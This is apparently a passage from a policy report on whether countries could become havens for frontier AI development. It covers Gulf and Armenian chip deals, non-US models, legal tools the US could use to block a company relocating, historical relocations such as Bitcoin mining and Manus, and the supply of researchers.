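The UAE won't decide how to use most of its chips. Chavez describes a preliminary agreement under which the country could import up to 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year, with 100,000 going to G42 and 400,000 to American companies such as Microsoft and Oracle. He expected the licences to exclude Chinese technology and personnel, require detailed usage logs, and let American officials inspect the sites. In November 2025, G42 and Humain each received authorisation to buy up to 35,000 GB300s, subject to strict security and reporting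 requirements.

G42 had already made large concessions to become an acceptable customer. It removed Huawei equipment, sold its stakes in Chinese technology companies and agreed to check its business partners against American blacklists. In 2024 it sold Microsoft a minority stake for $1.5 billion and gave it a board seat. The two companies also signed a binding agreement on security and export law, with financial penalties for breaches, arbitration in London and a joint committee to check compliance. When Washington approved the first chips for this partnership, Microsoft had to run them itself, in a separate area inside G42's data centres. The Emirati government also promised to invest in American data centres at least as large and powerful as those it was building at home.

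Some Emirati companies keep more of the computing for themselves. CairoScene's *Abu Dhabi's Aleria Deploys 16,000 Nvidia Chips to Boost Sovereign AI* (August 2026) described an expansion for local use, although it too included a new data centre in the United States.

Saudi Arabia's plans look more independent. Chavez compares four Gulf deals and expects the host to own and operate everything from the building to the software only in Nvidia's deal with Humain. But the first 18,000 chips would use only about 36 megawatts of a planned 500-megawatt site. In September 2026 Humain was trying to raise an initial $2.5 billion from investors, according to the Saudi newspaper الاقتصادية's report *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026). At $38 billion per gigawatt, that would pay for about 66 megawatts, or 1% of the plan.

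Humain also needs American customers. A month later it agreed to add 84 megawatts of Nvidia systems, and The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026) reported that 50 megawatts were for an unnamed American company.

Armenia is closer to the small, poor country people tend to imagine as a haven. Its economy is smaller than Iceland's, and it needs an American licence for advanced chips because it belongs to Country Group D:1. Firebird announced a $500 million data centre there with Nvidia and the Armenian government in June 2025. In August, Armenia signed a memorandum with the United States on AI and semiconductors at the White House meeting that also produced a peace declaration with Azerbaijan. The United States approved the first chips that autumn and a much larger number in February 2026, when Vice President JD Vance visited Yerevan. The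 planned 50,000 chips would have the computing power of about 125,000 H100s, enough for three or four frontier-sized runs at once. Armenia got access to them by moving closer to the United States, which could stop later deliveries if the relationship worsened.

Norway had to concede much less because its companies need no licence. In July 2025 Nscale and Aker announced Stargate Norway, near Narvik, with OpenAI as the first customer and a target of 100,000 Nvidia chips by the end of 2026. They promised Norwegian start-ups and researchers priority access to some of its computing. In September 2025 Microsoft agreed to pay about $6.2 billion over five years for capacity at Narvik. Norway's government has no chip agreement with Washington to break, but the site still depends on American customers and an American chip supplier.

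### The models they have trained

Countries outside the United States and China have expanded their hosting of AI infrastructure much faster than their development of frontier models. The United States and China account for nearly all the training compute in Epoch AI's database of notable models, according to a chart by the writer Dror Poleg. Google DeepMind works at the frontier and has its headquarters in London, but it belongs to an American company that also supplies its chips.

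The best-known models from elsewhere used a small fraction of the 10^26 FLOP of a current frontier release.

| Model | Released | Training compute | Chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 180B (UAE) | September 2023 | 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP | Up to 4,096 A100s |
| Apertus 70B (Switzerland) | September 2025 | 6.7 × 10^24 FLOP | Up to 4,096 GH200s |
| K2-V2 (UAE) | December 2025 | About 5 × 10^24 FLOP | Not published |
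| Mistral Large 3 (France) | December 2025 | Probably below 2 × 10^25 FLOP | 3,000 H200s |

The figures for Falcon and K2-V2 use the standard approximation of six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. Mistral has not published enough to do the same calculation, but 3,000 H200s running at 40% of their peak speed with 16-bit numbers would perform 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP in six months, and the run probably took less time than that.

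Falcon 180B came closest to the frontier of its day. Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute trained it on chips rented from Amazon, and its technical report has only 14 authors. The model scored about 70% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. That matched GPT-3.5, which powered the first version of ChatGPT, while GPT-4 scored 86%. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, five to six times as much as Falcon 180B. The institute then turned to smaller models, and the largest in its 2025 Falcon-H1 family has 34 billion parameters.

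The UAE's K2 models, which are unrelated to Moonshot's Kimi K2, come from Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI). The university and G42 released K2 Think in September 2025 and advertised mathematics scores close to those of much larger models. They built it by post-training Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Researchers at ETH Zurich objected that K2 Think's training data included some of the test problems and that the comparisons with other models were unfair.

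MBZUAI trained K2-V2, a 70-billion-parameter model, from scratch. It reported that K2-V2 beat Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, released in September 2024, and approached Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, released in April 2025. That puts K2-V2 roughly eight to fifteen months behind Chinese open-weight models, which were behind the frontier. In January 2026 the university released a second version of K2 Think, built on K2-V2 instead of Qwen. This removed an awkward dependence on Chinese technology while the UAE was seeking American chips, though that may not have been the reason for the change.

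Apertus has the clearest record because its makers published its data, code and weights. The Swiss universities EPFL and ETH Zurich trained it with the national supercomputing centre in Lugano, and the technical report lists about a hundred authors. On a set of general language tests, the base model was about level with Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, which was fourteen months old and had never been Meta's strongest model. The Swiss team also accepted limits that a commercial laboratory might not, such as excluding websites whose owners had opted out of AI training.

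Mistral is the strongest independent developer outside the United States and China. It has several hundred employees and trained Mistral Large 3 from scratch. At release, Mistral said the model ranked second among open-weight non-reasoning models on LMArena, where users vote between anonymous answers. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already had better closed models. In March 2026, Mistral borrowed $830 million to help buy 13,800 Nvidia GB300 chips for a data centre near Paris. Together, these chips could perform 10^26 FLOP in just under 90 days.

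France is a large economy and applies the EU's AI law, so Mistral is better evidence of what a well-funded newcomer can do than of what a haven can do. The UAE is a better test of a haven. At 40% of peak speed, the 35,000 GB300s that G42 may buy could repeat the whole K2-V2 training run in less than two days. If those chips have arrived, a shortage of chips can no longer explain why the country's models are so far behind. The more likely reasons are a shortage of experiments and experienced researchers, and a decision to rent the computing power to companies that already have both.

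### Independence or a closer tie?

So far, countries that host American chips have mostly gained closer ties to the United States. Chavez calls the Gulf arrangements "hybrid sovereignty" because the host pays for and owns the buildings, while American companies often control the cloud software, the chips and the models. Stanford HAI's *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* similarly finds that the "sovereign AI" products of Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon and OpenAI often change how a country depends on foreign suppliers, but don't end that dependence.

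Companies have a commercial reason to keep it that way. Leicht points out in *The Future of AI Export Deals* that a developer can make it costly for a country to switch suppliers, by requiring the use of its models in a contract or by supplying chips designed to run them especially well. The more it does so, the less independence the buyer gets. Leicht thinks imported computing is often not sovereign in the way a country would want its food or energy supply to be, because the buyer still needs maintenance and new models from the seller.

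A host country that wanted independence would also struggle to compete on price. Lokshin (2026), in *Cheap Energy Might Not Be Enough*, modelled trade in AI computing among 85 countries and found that production costs differ by only 12% to 20%, because hardware dominates the cost and sells at world prices. Small worries about regulation, finance or trust can therefore cancel out the benefit of cheap power. Lokshin lists political alignment with the buyer's country among customers' needs. A haven could attract a company because it didn't follow that country's rules, but it would probably lose many ordinary customers and much of the income that pays for the chips.

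### What can the host demand from its guest?

The contrary view is that a host gains power over the companies that depend on it. The Tony Blair Institute's *Sovereignty in the Age of AI* argues that a country doesn't need to control every part of AI if it becomes indispensable in one, such as energy. Lehdonvirta compared countries with AI data centres to oil producers, which have had an outsized influence on world affairs because others need what they control. The first Oxford census makes the legal argument that a government can enforce its rules much more easily on computers inside its borders than on those abroad.

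A country with spare electricity has a strong bargaining position before construction starts. The Carnegie Endowment estimates that a one-year delay costs a 100-megawatt American data centre more than $500 million over its lifetime, so a company should be willing to pay at least twice American power prices to open a year earlier. A government that can offer a quick connection could ask for a share of the computing or an investment in local research in return. Carnegie ranks the UAE and the United States as the most competitive countries for data centres.

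The economist Raymond Vernon's 1971 theory of the "obsolescing bargain" holds that a host country's bargaining position grows stronger after a foreign company has built a mine or oil field, because the company can't take it away. The theory fits AI data centres badly. At Stargate UAE, the host has paid for the campus, so it would lose much of its own money if OpenAI left. The chips also lose their value within several years, and the host needs American permission to replace them. OpenAI has 1.9 gigawatts elsewhere, so it could survive losing the first 200 megawatts in Abu Dhabi, although losing a whole gigawatt would hurt far more.

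The Gulf states can also offer money. Lee (2026), in *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*, reports that regional funds were discussing joining a financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion. A company that needs this money would listen to its investors, but those investors would also have reason to avoid endangering the company's standing in Washington.

A host country could therefore probably get better terms for itself, but it would struggle to protect the AI companies it hosts from American law. It might have more influence while the rules are still under discussion. If Congress considered a limit on large training runs that applied to American companies abroad, the UAE could argue that the limit would leave its expensive campus idle, and it could link the issue to its investments in the United States. The companies that rent the campus would have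 a strong incentive to support the UAE's case.

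## Could an existing frontier company leave, and what do past relocations show?

An American frontier company probably couldn't leave the United States against the federal government's wishes, because the government can stop it from taking its chips, money and model weights. With the government's consent, it could do a growing share of its work abroad. Past relocations in other industries show that companies can move equipment across borders within months if nobody stops them, and that a home government can still exercise power over a company that has formally moved.

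### What a president could block

Redwood Research considers a company that wants to escape US government control, perhaps because of restrictive federal rules or political pressure. Renting from American cloud providers would keep the company under that control, so it would have to move its chips, staff, money and intellectual property abroad, above all its model weights.

Of the things a frontier company would need to move abroad, chips are the easiest for the US government to stop. Under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), a company that ships its servers to its own building abroad is exporting them, even though it sells nothing. Smuggling wouldn't solve the problem, because smugglers often move a few thousand chips at a time, while a leading company would have to move millions out of data centres that officials already know about.

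A president could cut off a departing company's money using the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), the 1977 law behind most American sanctions. The president first declares a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" from abroad, and can then freeze property or block transactions in which a foreign country or person has an interest. Congress doesn't have to approve, and violators can go to prison. Almost any relocation would involve a foreign landlord, bank or supplier, so Redwood Research expects the law to apply even to a company that left its chips behind. Nearly every large international bank does business in the United States and would therefore have to turn the company away, making it hard even to pay salaries.

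IEEPA's requirement of a foreign threat could be an obstacle, since the president would have to explain what threat arises abroad when an American company moves to, say, Norway. Redwood Research thinks the requirement's wording is broad enough to cover frontier AI outside American control. It also thinks the court ruling against President Trump's tariffs would help companies little, because tariffs are taxes and a ban on transactions is not. Another limit is the Berman Amendment, which bars the use of IEEPA against "informational materials". Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* says an AI model and its outputs arguably fall under that exception.

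Weights are much harder to stop physically, because a company can copy them abroad in under half an hour. Redwood Research's argument therefore relies on deterrence. If a very capable model appeared abroad without a large training run to explain it, investigators would suspect a transfer and could arrest the executives involved. The threat of arrest would be weaker against people who never planned to return.

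Neither law stops employees from leaving the country, though a move by hundreds of them would soon become public. They also may not want to go. Redwood Research doubts that they could compete with the companies still in the United States using only what they remember.

All this assumes the company wants to remain a leader. A group that only wanted to train one model with the compute of a current release could rent the equivalent of 32,500 H100s abroad without moving any chips. The argument is therefore much stronger against a whole company relocating than against a small group breaking away.

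### Leicht's alternative: expand slowly

In February 2026 the Pentagon announced that it would designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, after the company refused to allow its models to be used for mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Some Europeans suggested inviting Anthropic to move. A week later, Leicht argued in *Can You Poach A Frontier Lab?* that this would fail because of compute and capital markets.

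Anthropic had about a million of Amazon's Trainium2 chips coming online through a single project with a 2.2-gigawatt campus. The European Union's public supercomputers had roughly 57,000 accelerators in total. A planned one-gigawatt site in France had only a memorandum of understanding, and the EU's "AI gigafactories" would not open before 2028. If Anthropic moved to Europe, it could not count on using its US-based chips from there, because the US government could restrict a foreign company's remote access to them.

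A move would also have disrupted Anthropic's plan to go public before OpenAI. Leicht thought Anthropic would have to reassure underwriters and investors that the move hadn't damaged its prospects, and accept a weaker listing in London, perhaps in late 2027. Anthropic has since filed to go public, which will presumably make leaving later even harder, because new shareholders will have bought into an American company.

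Leicht also warned that a public invitation meant to help Anthropic would harm it. Since everyone in Washington knew the company couldn't leave, the offer would give it no bargaining power, and it would have to refuse forcefully to avoid looking disloyal.

Leicht instead wants a sizeable minority of American developers' computing and business to move gradually to allied democracies. Canada and European countries could start by asking the companies what they need. They might then offer government contracts, money from pension and sovereign wealth funds, quick permits for data centres with their own power plants, and copyright rules at least as liberal as those in the United States. The US government would have to see the plan as investment in American firms, and would keep the right to limit technology transfers.

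Redwood Research expects even a gradual departure to provoke a substantial backlash. So far the US government has tolerated, and often encouraged, American companies' use of data centres abroad, including in the Gulf and Norway. But those companies kept their headquarters and owners in the United States. Expanding abroad slowly makes it easier to leave later, but it does not make leaving legal. Many of Leicht's preferred host countries also have their own AI rules.

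The AI Diffusion Rule would have limited this drift directly. According to the text in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), "universal validated end user" status would have let an American company build in many countries without separate licences. To qualify, the company had to keep at least half its AI computing in the United States, with no more than 25% outside a group of close allies and no more than 7% in any one country outside that group. These limits disappeared with the rest of the rule, and nothing similar has replaced them.

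### The order of 12 June 2026

The Commerce Department has already acted quickly against a frontier developer. On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a letter from the department about two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the letter required a licence for any export, reexport or in-country transfer, and for any release to a foreign person, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic could not separate users by nationality at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

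The two sides disagreed about the reason. Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) reports that David Sacks said a trusted partner had bypassed Fable's safeguards and Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the bypass had found only a few minor, previously known software flaws, which other public models could also find.

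Commerce relied on two legal grounds. One was a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert cited by the Miami Herald said Commerce had never used that power. The other was an EAR provision on goods that might reach military intelligence users in certain countries, such as China and Russia.

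Both grounds were open to challenge. The EAR provision concerns certain countries, but the letter covered foreigners from every country. Commerce had also said for years that using software over a network was not an export, and someone who sends a prompt to Fable receives an answer, not the weights. In January 2026 the House had passed a bill to bring remote access under export controls, which suggests that many members thought existing law didn't cover it. The government could reply that users can copy some of a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. The Harvard Law Review essay argues that this is unconvincing, because giving a foreigner in the United States a finished program isn't a deemed export under the EAR, even though a skilled person can partly reconstruct its source code.

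The process was quick and informal. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that no interagency review had taken place and none was required. On 26 June, Commerce exempted some trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign staff from the restriction on Mythos 5. It soon lifted the controls on both models, and access returned on 1 July. Fox Business could not establish why the government had changed its mind (*Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). A legal technology company with employees in Canada had sued, but it dropped the case once access returned, so no court ruled on the order.

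An order against relocation would have a firmer legal basis. Rozenshtein considers model weights the clearest fit for export law because they are the technology itself, and a company that moved abroad would have to take them. Commerce could also use the rule on foreign employees to deny some of the company's engineers access to the model while they were still in California.

### The short life of ECCN 4E091

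For a time, the United States specifically controlled exports of model weights. The EAR identify controlled goods by an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN), and the Diffusion Rule of January 2025 created one for weights, 4E091. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025), it covered closed-weight models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Anyone could still publish weights openly.

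The control's effect on a relocation would have depended on where the company had its headquarters. An exception let companies from the United States and close allies keep weights in most other countries if the storage met security standards. An American developer could have stored a model in Norway, but it would have lost the exception by moving its headquarters to the UAE. The control also covered weights trained abroad on chips subject to American export controls, so a company founded in Paraguay that used such chips would have needed a licence to send its own model to another country.

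GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision by Congress's audit office, found that the rule remained legally in effect, although many people had taken the Trump administration's promise not to enforce it as a repeal. ECCN 4E091 was therefore still in the regulations in June 2026, when Commerce chose other grounds for its letter to Anthropic. BIS deleted the entry on 19 November 2026.

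Two weeks later, Anthropic's disclosure about its training compute showed that the threshold would have missed most of the Claude models released in 2026. A new control would need some other test, such as measured capability.

The repeal leaves a gap in Redwood Research's argument. No general rule now specifically covers model weights, so unless one of the EAR's older restrictions applied, the US government would have to send a letter in advance to stop a company from copying its model to a friendly country. It could still act against the company's money and chips afterwards, but it couldn't be sure of recovering every copy.

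### Would courts or allies protect the company?

Courts might help a company that can prove the government is punishing it for its opinions. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled on 27 August, in *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), that the Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were illegal. She found that officials had retaliated against protected speech, denied the company a hearing and exceeded their powers under the procurement law. The government's whole justification was a four-page memorandum that officials wrote after two of the three measures had been taken.

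The ruling came six months after the measures began, and Fortune (2026) expected the government to fight it. In April, another court had declined to suspend the designation. It contrasted financial harm to one company with the military's need for AI during a war (Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk*). Six months without chips or bank accounts could ruin a company while it was relocating.

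An export order would also be harder to overturn than the Pentagon's designation. Several of Anthropic's successful claims relied on the general law under which courts review federal agencies, and the 2018 act exempts export control decisions from that law. The company could still argue that an order violated the Constitution or went beyond the statute, but a government with a documented security concern would have a much stronger case than the Pentagon did.

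Allied governments have a poor record of protecting companies from American sanctions. When the United States restored sanctions on Iran in 2018, the EU forbade European companies to comply with them. Many large ones, including the French oil company Total, left Iran anyway because they needed American banks and customers. A frontier developer would depend on American suppliers even more than those companies depended on American banks and customers.

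A company founded abroad has no American headquarters, accounts or weights to move. Mistral, for example, has never needed US permission to be based in France. The United States could still refuse a foreign developer chips or impose sanctions on it, but would have to do so openly against another country's company. A haven may find it easier to grow a new developer than to attract an established one, if it can accept starting far behind.

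### Bitcoin miners after China's ban

The fastest recent relocation of computing followed China's ban on Bitcoin mining in June 2021. Miners run machines that make enormous numbers of guesses at a mathematical puzzle, and the winner of each round earns new coins. Rauchs (2021) found in *Geographic shift* that the total speed of these guesses, called the hashrate, fell by 38% in June, based on data that mining pools shared with the University of Cambridge.

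The hashrate then recovered within months. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022) reports a low of 57 exahashes per second (57 billion billion guesses) on 27 June 2021 and a rise to 194 by 21 December, almost the level before the ban. Some of the increase came from new machines, so it overstates how many old ones moved abroad.

| Country | Share before the ban | August 2021 | January 2022 |
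|---|---|---|---|
| China | About 38% | 0% reported | 21.1% |
| United States | 16.8% | 35.4% | 37.8% |
| Kazakhstan | 8.2% | 18.1% | 13.2% |
| Russia | 6.8% | 11% | 4.7% |

The country that gained the most mining was large and rich, with cheap power in some regions and states that welcomed miners. Kazakhstan looked more like a haven, but its boom was short. Mining there peaked at 27 exahashes per second in October 2021. At 40 to 60 joules per trillion hashes, roughly what machines of the time used, that would have taken 1.1 to 1.6 gigawatts, or about a tenth of the country's average electricity supply. Repeated power cuts followed, then a week-long internet shutdown during political unrest in January 2022. The government raised taxes on miners and began closing unregistered sites. A single large AI data centre could put similar pressure on a grid of that size, although officials would know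 where it was, unlike the unregistered mines.

Much of the Chinese industry never left. Reported mining in China fell to zero in July and August, then jumped to 22% of the world total in September. The Cambridge researchers doubted that anyone could have rebuilt so much in a month, and thought many miners had continued in secret, using foreign internet addresses until they felt safer. Those addresses probably also explain why the data showed shares of 2% to 3% for Germany and Ireland, which had no known mining industry.

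Frontier training is much harder to move or hide than Bitcoin mining. A mining machine works alone, needs only a slow internet connection, and can run in a shed beside a small power plant. A training cluster normally needs thousands of chips connected by very fast links, and engineers who can keep it running. China also let miners take their machines out of the country, whereas the United States could stop accelerators at the border. Bitcoin mining is a better guide to what might happen if governments banned people from using models they had already downloaded.

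### Manus and Beijing's long reach

Manus, which develops AI agents, is the closest recent case of an AI company leaving a major power. Xiao Hong founded it in China in 2022. It raised $75 million in April 2025 in a round led by the American investor Benchmark, and moved to Singapore that July under pressure from the United States (Caixin Global (2026)). In December, Meta announced it was buying Manus for about $2 billion and would close Manus's remaining operations in China.

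China's government objected that Manus still relied on Chinese talent and technology. In March 2026 it barred Xiao and his co-founder Ji Yichao from leaving the country, and on 27 April it ordered Meta to undo the purchase, according to The Next Web's *China orders Meta to unwind its $2 billion acquisition of Manus*. The order was one sentence long and gave no reasons. The law firm O'Melveny noted that the order referred to the Manus "project" rather than a particular company, which let Beijing disregard the registration in Singapore.

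Meta complied. Early investors, including Tencent, planned to buy Manus back for $2 billion and considered a joint venture incorporated in China, as The Business Times' *Manus original investors plan to buy back AI firm from Meta* (2026) reported in June. Two months later, Manus was operating independently again.

China did not stop Manus from moving to Singapore and intervened only months later, when Manus tried to join an American company. The case is still discouraging for anyone planning to relocate a frontier developer, because Manus was far easier to move. It built its product largely on other companies' models, so it had no vast computing clusters to leave behind. China regained control mainly through the founders, who were within its reach. An American president has no similar routine power to stop executives who face no criminal charges from leaving the country, but has much more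 power over the chips they would need.

### Threats to leave over AI laws

AI companies have sometimes suggested that strict laws would drive them away, but then stayed. In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company would try to comply with the EU's planned AI law but would "cease operating" there if it couldn't. Two days later he said it had no plans to leave. OpenAI later opened offices in several EU countries, and in 2025 it signed the code of practice that helps developers comply with the law.

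In August 2024 OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of large models, partly because it said engineers and entrepreneurs might leave the state. The bill's sponsor, Scott Wiener, replied that the bill would apply to any developer doing business in California, wherever it was based. The governor vetoed the bill, so the prediction was never tested. A weaker state law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026, and OpenAI and Anthropic are still based in San Francisco.

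These cases are weak evidence of how companies would respond to a limit on training itself. Altman was talking about leaving the European market, which would have meant losing OpenAI's customers there but not moving its laboratory. SB 53 mostly requires companies to publish safety plans and report incidents, and no frontier developer would abandon its staff and data centres over that. The threats may still have influenced lawmakers. If Redwood Research is right that the US government would block a departure, federal lawmakers can safely give such threats less weight.

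### Factories and environmental rules

Economists have spent decades testing a similar worry, that strict environmental rules push factories into "pollution havens". Most find a small effect. Dechezleprêtre and Sato, who reviewed the research in 2017, concluded that the rules had some influence on trade and the location of plants, but much less than factors such as transport costs, access to markets and the quality of the workforce.

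The effect is larger for the industries that face the highest costs. Levinson and Taylor (2008) studied American trade with Canada and Mexico in 130 industries between 1977 and 1986, and found that imports rose most in the industries where pollution control costs had risen most. Hanna (2010) estimated that stricter air pollution rules raised the foreign output of affected American multinationals by 9%. The extra investment didn't go disproportionately to developing countries.

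Ederington, Levinson and Minier (2005) suggested that the average effect is so small partly because the most polluting industries tend to have the heaviest plants, which are the hardest to move. Frontier AI also depends on expensive, fixed data centres. But their chips wear out or become obsolete within several years, so a company could relocate much faster than a steelmaker by installing its next generation of hardware in another country.

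Battery recycling may be the best comparison for a strict limit on AI development. In 2009 the United States made its limit on airborne lead ten times stricter. Tanaka, Teshima and Verhoogen (2022) found that exports of used batteries to Mexico then rose sharply, and that the health of newborns near Mexican recycling plants worsened. Mexican recyclers already had working plants and could legally import the batteries. An AI haven would need a suitable data centre and a continuing supply of chips, and the country that imposed the limit might control that supply.

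## Would the researchers come?

A haven could probably hire enough people to train a model like last year's best, but not enough to keep up with the companies that made it. Governments have less control over researchers than over chips, because researchers can usually travel abroad without an export licence. The haven's difficulty is persuading a fairly small number of the right people to move there.

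### How many people does it take?

Developers usually list the people who worked on a model, and these lists are the best public guide to the size of the technical team.

| Developer and model | Released | People credited |
|---|---|---|
| Google, Gemini 2.5 | 2025 | More than 3,000 |
| Meta, Llama 3 | 2024 | More than 500 |
| OpenAI, GPT-4 | 2023 | About 280 |
| DeepSeek, V3 | 2024 | About 200, mostly researchers and engineers |
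| Moonshot, Kimi K2 | 2025 | About 170 |
| Mistral, Mistral 7B | 2023 | 18 |

Companies differ in whom they credit on their papers, and Google names people from across its AI organisation. Mistral 7B was a small model, never near the frontier, but DeepSeek's V3 and Moonshot's Kimi K2 came close to the best American models of their day. Moonshot had only about 300 employees in late 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic now employ thousands each, many of them in sales, policy and customer support.

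Far fewer people know how to manage a very large training run. OpenAI named fewer than 20 core contributors to GPT-4's pretraining, with jobs such as finding faulty hardware and keeping the run going. In a company video from April 2025, OpenAI researcher Alex Paino estimated that five to ten people could retrain a model like GPT-4 with the software and knowledge the company had by then. GPT-4.5, then new, had taken hundreds of people.

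Experienced people can also get a new team going quickly. Mistral's three founders came from the Paris offices of Google DeepMind and Meta, and the two from Meta had worked on the first Llama model. They released Mistral 7B about five months after starting the company.

To match a current frontier release, a haven might therefore need 20 to 50 people who have worked on large training runs, plus 100 to 200 good engineers. This is a guess from a few cases, two of them in China, where good engineers are plentiful. A small country would have to bring in most of both groups.

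### Where top researchers work and move

The best-known study of top researchers, MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0*, is getting old. It covers researchers with papers at NeurIPS 2022, a selective AI conference, and treats them as roughly the top 20% of the field. About 42% of them worked in the United States, 28% in China and 30% elsewhere. Nearly half came from China, judging by where they earned their first degrees. At American institutions, people of American or Chinese origin made up 75% of the group, up from 58% in 2019, according to *China and U.S. in Battle for AI Tech Talent*.

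These researchers had also become less likely to move abroad. EA Crux Project's *AI Talent Concentration* notes that 42% worked outside their home country, down from 55% in 2019. It also mentions the new $100,000 fee for an American H-1B work visa, which could make other countries more attractive to foreign researchers.

The consultancy BCG has newer figures on a much broader group of AI workers, most of whom have presumably never worked on a frontier training run. *Global Talent Mobility Is Slowing and Shifting* counted 208,000 who had moved between countries. The UAE's share of arrivals rose by 3 percentage points compared with 2024, while the American share rose by 2.4. In the next edition, *Top Talent Tracker* (2026), AI was the only category of talent in which the United States made no gains.

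Data from conference papers leave out many of the people a haven would want most. *Attention and Money Is All You Need*, a University of Chicago working paper, links publication records to US census data on 42,000 AI researchers over two decades. It finds that researchers who move to industry publish less and patent more, and that they increasingly join large, established firms. No public study tracks the few hundred people who have carried out the largest training runs, and their employers have good reason not to want one.

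### Is money enough?

The best researchers are already very highly paid. The Chicago paper finds that the top 1% of publishing scientists in industry earn $1.5 million a year more than comparable academics, five times the gap in 2001. In 2025 the New York Times reported that Meta had offered one 24-year-old researcher, Matt Deitke, about $250 million over four years. Hiring twenty people at that price would cost $5 billion, five times as much as a site that could train a frontier model on GB200s. A small country with a large sovereign wealth fund could pay this, but few others could.

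The Gulf is the best test of whether money alone can attract researchers. Abu Dhabi has no income tax, offers long-term visas and has spent years recruiting. BCG's figures suggest that AI workers in general do move there, but experienced model builders seem harder to attract. In two projects that Abu Dhabi funded, much of the expertise stayed elsewhere. When MBZUAI, the university behind the K2 models, set up an institute for large models in 2025, it opened laboratories in Silicon Valley and Paris as well as Abu Dhabi. The Falcon team had relied partly on engineers from the French company LightOn, three of whom founded a new company, Adaptive ML, in Paris in 2023.

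Researchers also want good colleagues and enough chips to test their ideas. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to follow him to Microsoft. Apparently, nearly all of a laboratory's staff can agree to leave within days if they can stay together and the new employer has plenty of computing power. But almost none of them would have had to move house, whereas a move to Abu Dhabi or Asunción would affect partners' jobs and children's schools. The Iranian strikes have probably also made recruitment in the Gulf harder.

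If a haven's selling point was freedom from safety rules, some of the best researchers would presumably refuse to go because they support such rules. Others might go because they thought the rules were foolish or their own government was hostile. In June 2026, an export order briefly cut off Anthropic's foreign employees from its newest models, which gave foreign staff in America a reason to consider alternatives.

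### What governments and employers can forbid

Employers use mainly shares to keep staff, who usually earn them over several years and lose them if they leave early. This incentive to stay may soon weaken at Anthropic, because a stock market listing eventually lets employees sell their shares. Non-compete agreements matter less, since California does not enforce them. Google DeepMind has used them in Britain, reportedly for up to a year, but the host country's courts could ignore them.

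Trade secret law still applies to anyone who takes files. In January 2026 an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing AI secrets to benefit Chinese companies. It is much harder to prosecute someone for using what they remember, such as which experiments failed.

American export rules also restrict what "US persons" may do abroad. The term covers citizens, permanent residents and anyone in the United States. They need a licence to support certain weapons and military intelligence work and, since October 2022, advanced chip production in China. American equipment makers pulled staff out of Chinese chip plants within days of the chip rule. No similar rule stops an American from training an ordinary commercial model in Norway, but the Commerce Department could probably write one quickly.

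Security clearances restrict a smaller group, mostly people who have worked for the government. Three former American intelligence or military employees went to work for an Emirati company and were later charged over hacking and unlicensed defence services. To settle the charges, they agreed in 2021 to pay about $1.7 million and never hold a clearance again. The case shows that Gulf salaries can attract Americans with sensitive skills, and that the US government may take years to act.

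China controls its researchers much more directly. AFP's *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026) describes rules, in force since 15 September, that let officials stop citizens who break technology export regulations from leaving the country. People who engage in illegal activities abroad can also be barred from leaving for six months to three years after they return. A Chinese researcher working at a haven might therefore be unable to go back there after visiting family in China.

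Leading staff at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek have needed permission to travel since early 2026, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by the Ukrainian site InternetUA. Beijing has since extended the requirement to some executives' spouses and children, even for short trips, though the Taiwanese site Newtalk says this is not a complete ban. Bloomberg says the policy may push ambitious people to leave early in their careers. A haven might therefore find it easier to recruit Chinese students already abroad than DeepSeek's senior engineers.

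### What a newcomer can't learn from papers

Tacit knowledge is skill that people learn by doing and find hard to write down. The sociologist Harry Collins studied British laboratories that tried to copy a new kind of laser in the early 1970s. Each laboratory needed contact with people who had already built the laser, because written sources alone were not enough.

AI developers publish far more than companies in most other industries. DeepSeek's V3 report explains the model's design, how DeepSeek divided the work among chips and how it trained with 8-bit numbers. Anyone can download the model's weights and examine or retrain them. But developers rarely publish their training data or full lists of failed experiments, and outsiders can't tell from a finished model why its makers chose one method over others.

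Some of the missing knowledge is how to respond when training goes wrong. Meta published the logbook of OPT-175B, its 2022 attempt to reproduce GPT-3. Over two months, hardware failures led to at least 35 manual restarts, and the team replaced more than 100 machines. When the model's errors suddenly increased, the engineers had to choose an earlier saved copy and a new setting without knowing whether either would help. During GPT-4.5's training, OpenAI traced several apparently separate problems to one rare bug in a basic function for adding numbers. That explanation had received the fewest votes when the team voted on likely causes.

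Experience also helps people judge which small experiments to trust. A change that improves a small model may not help one a thousand times larger, and a developer with little computing power can't waste much of it on mistakes.

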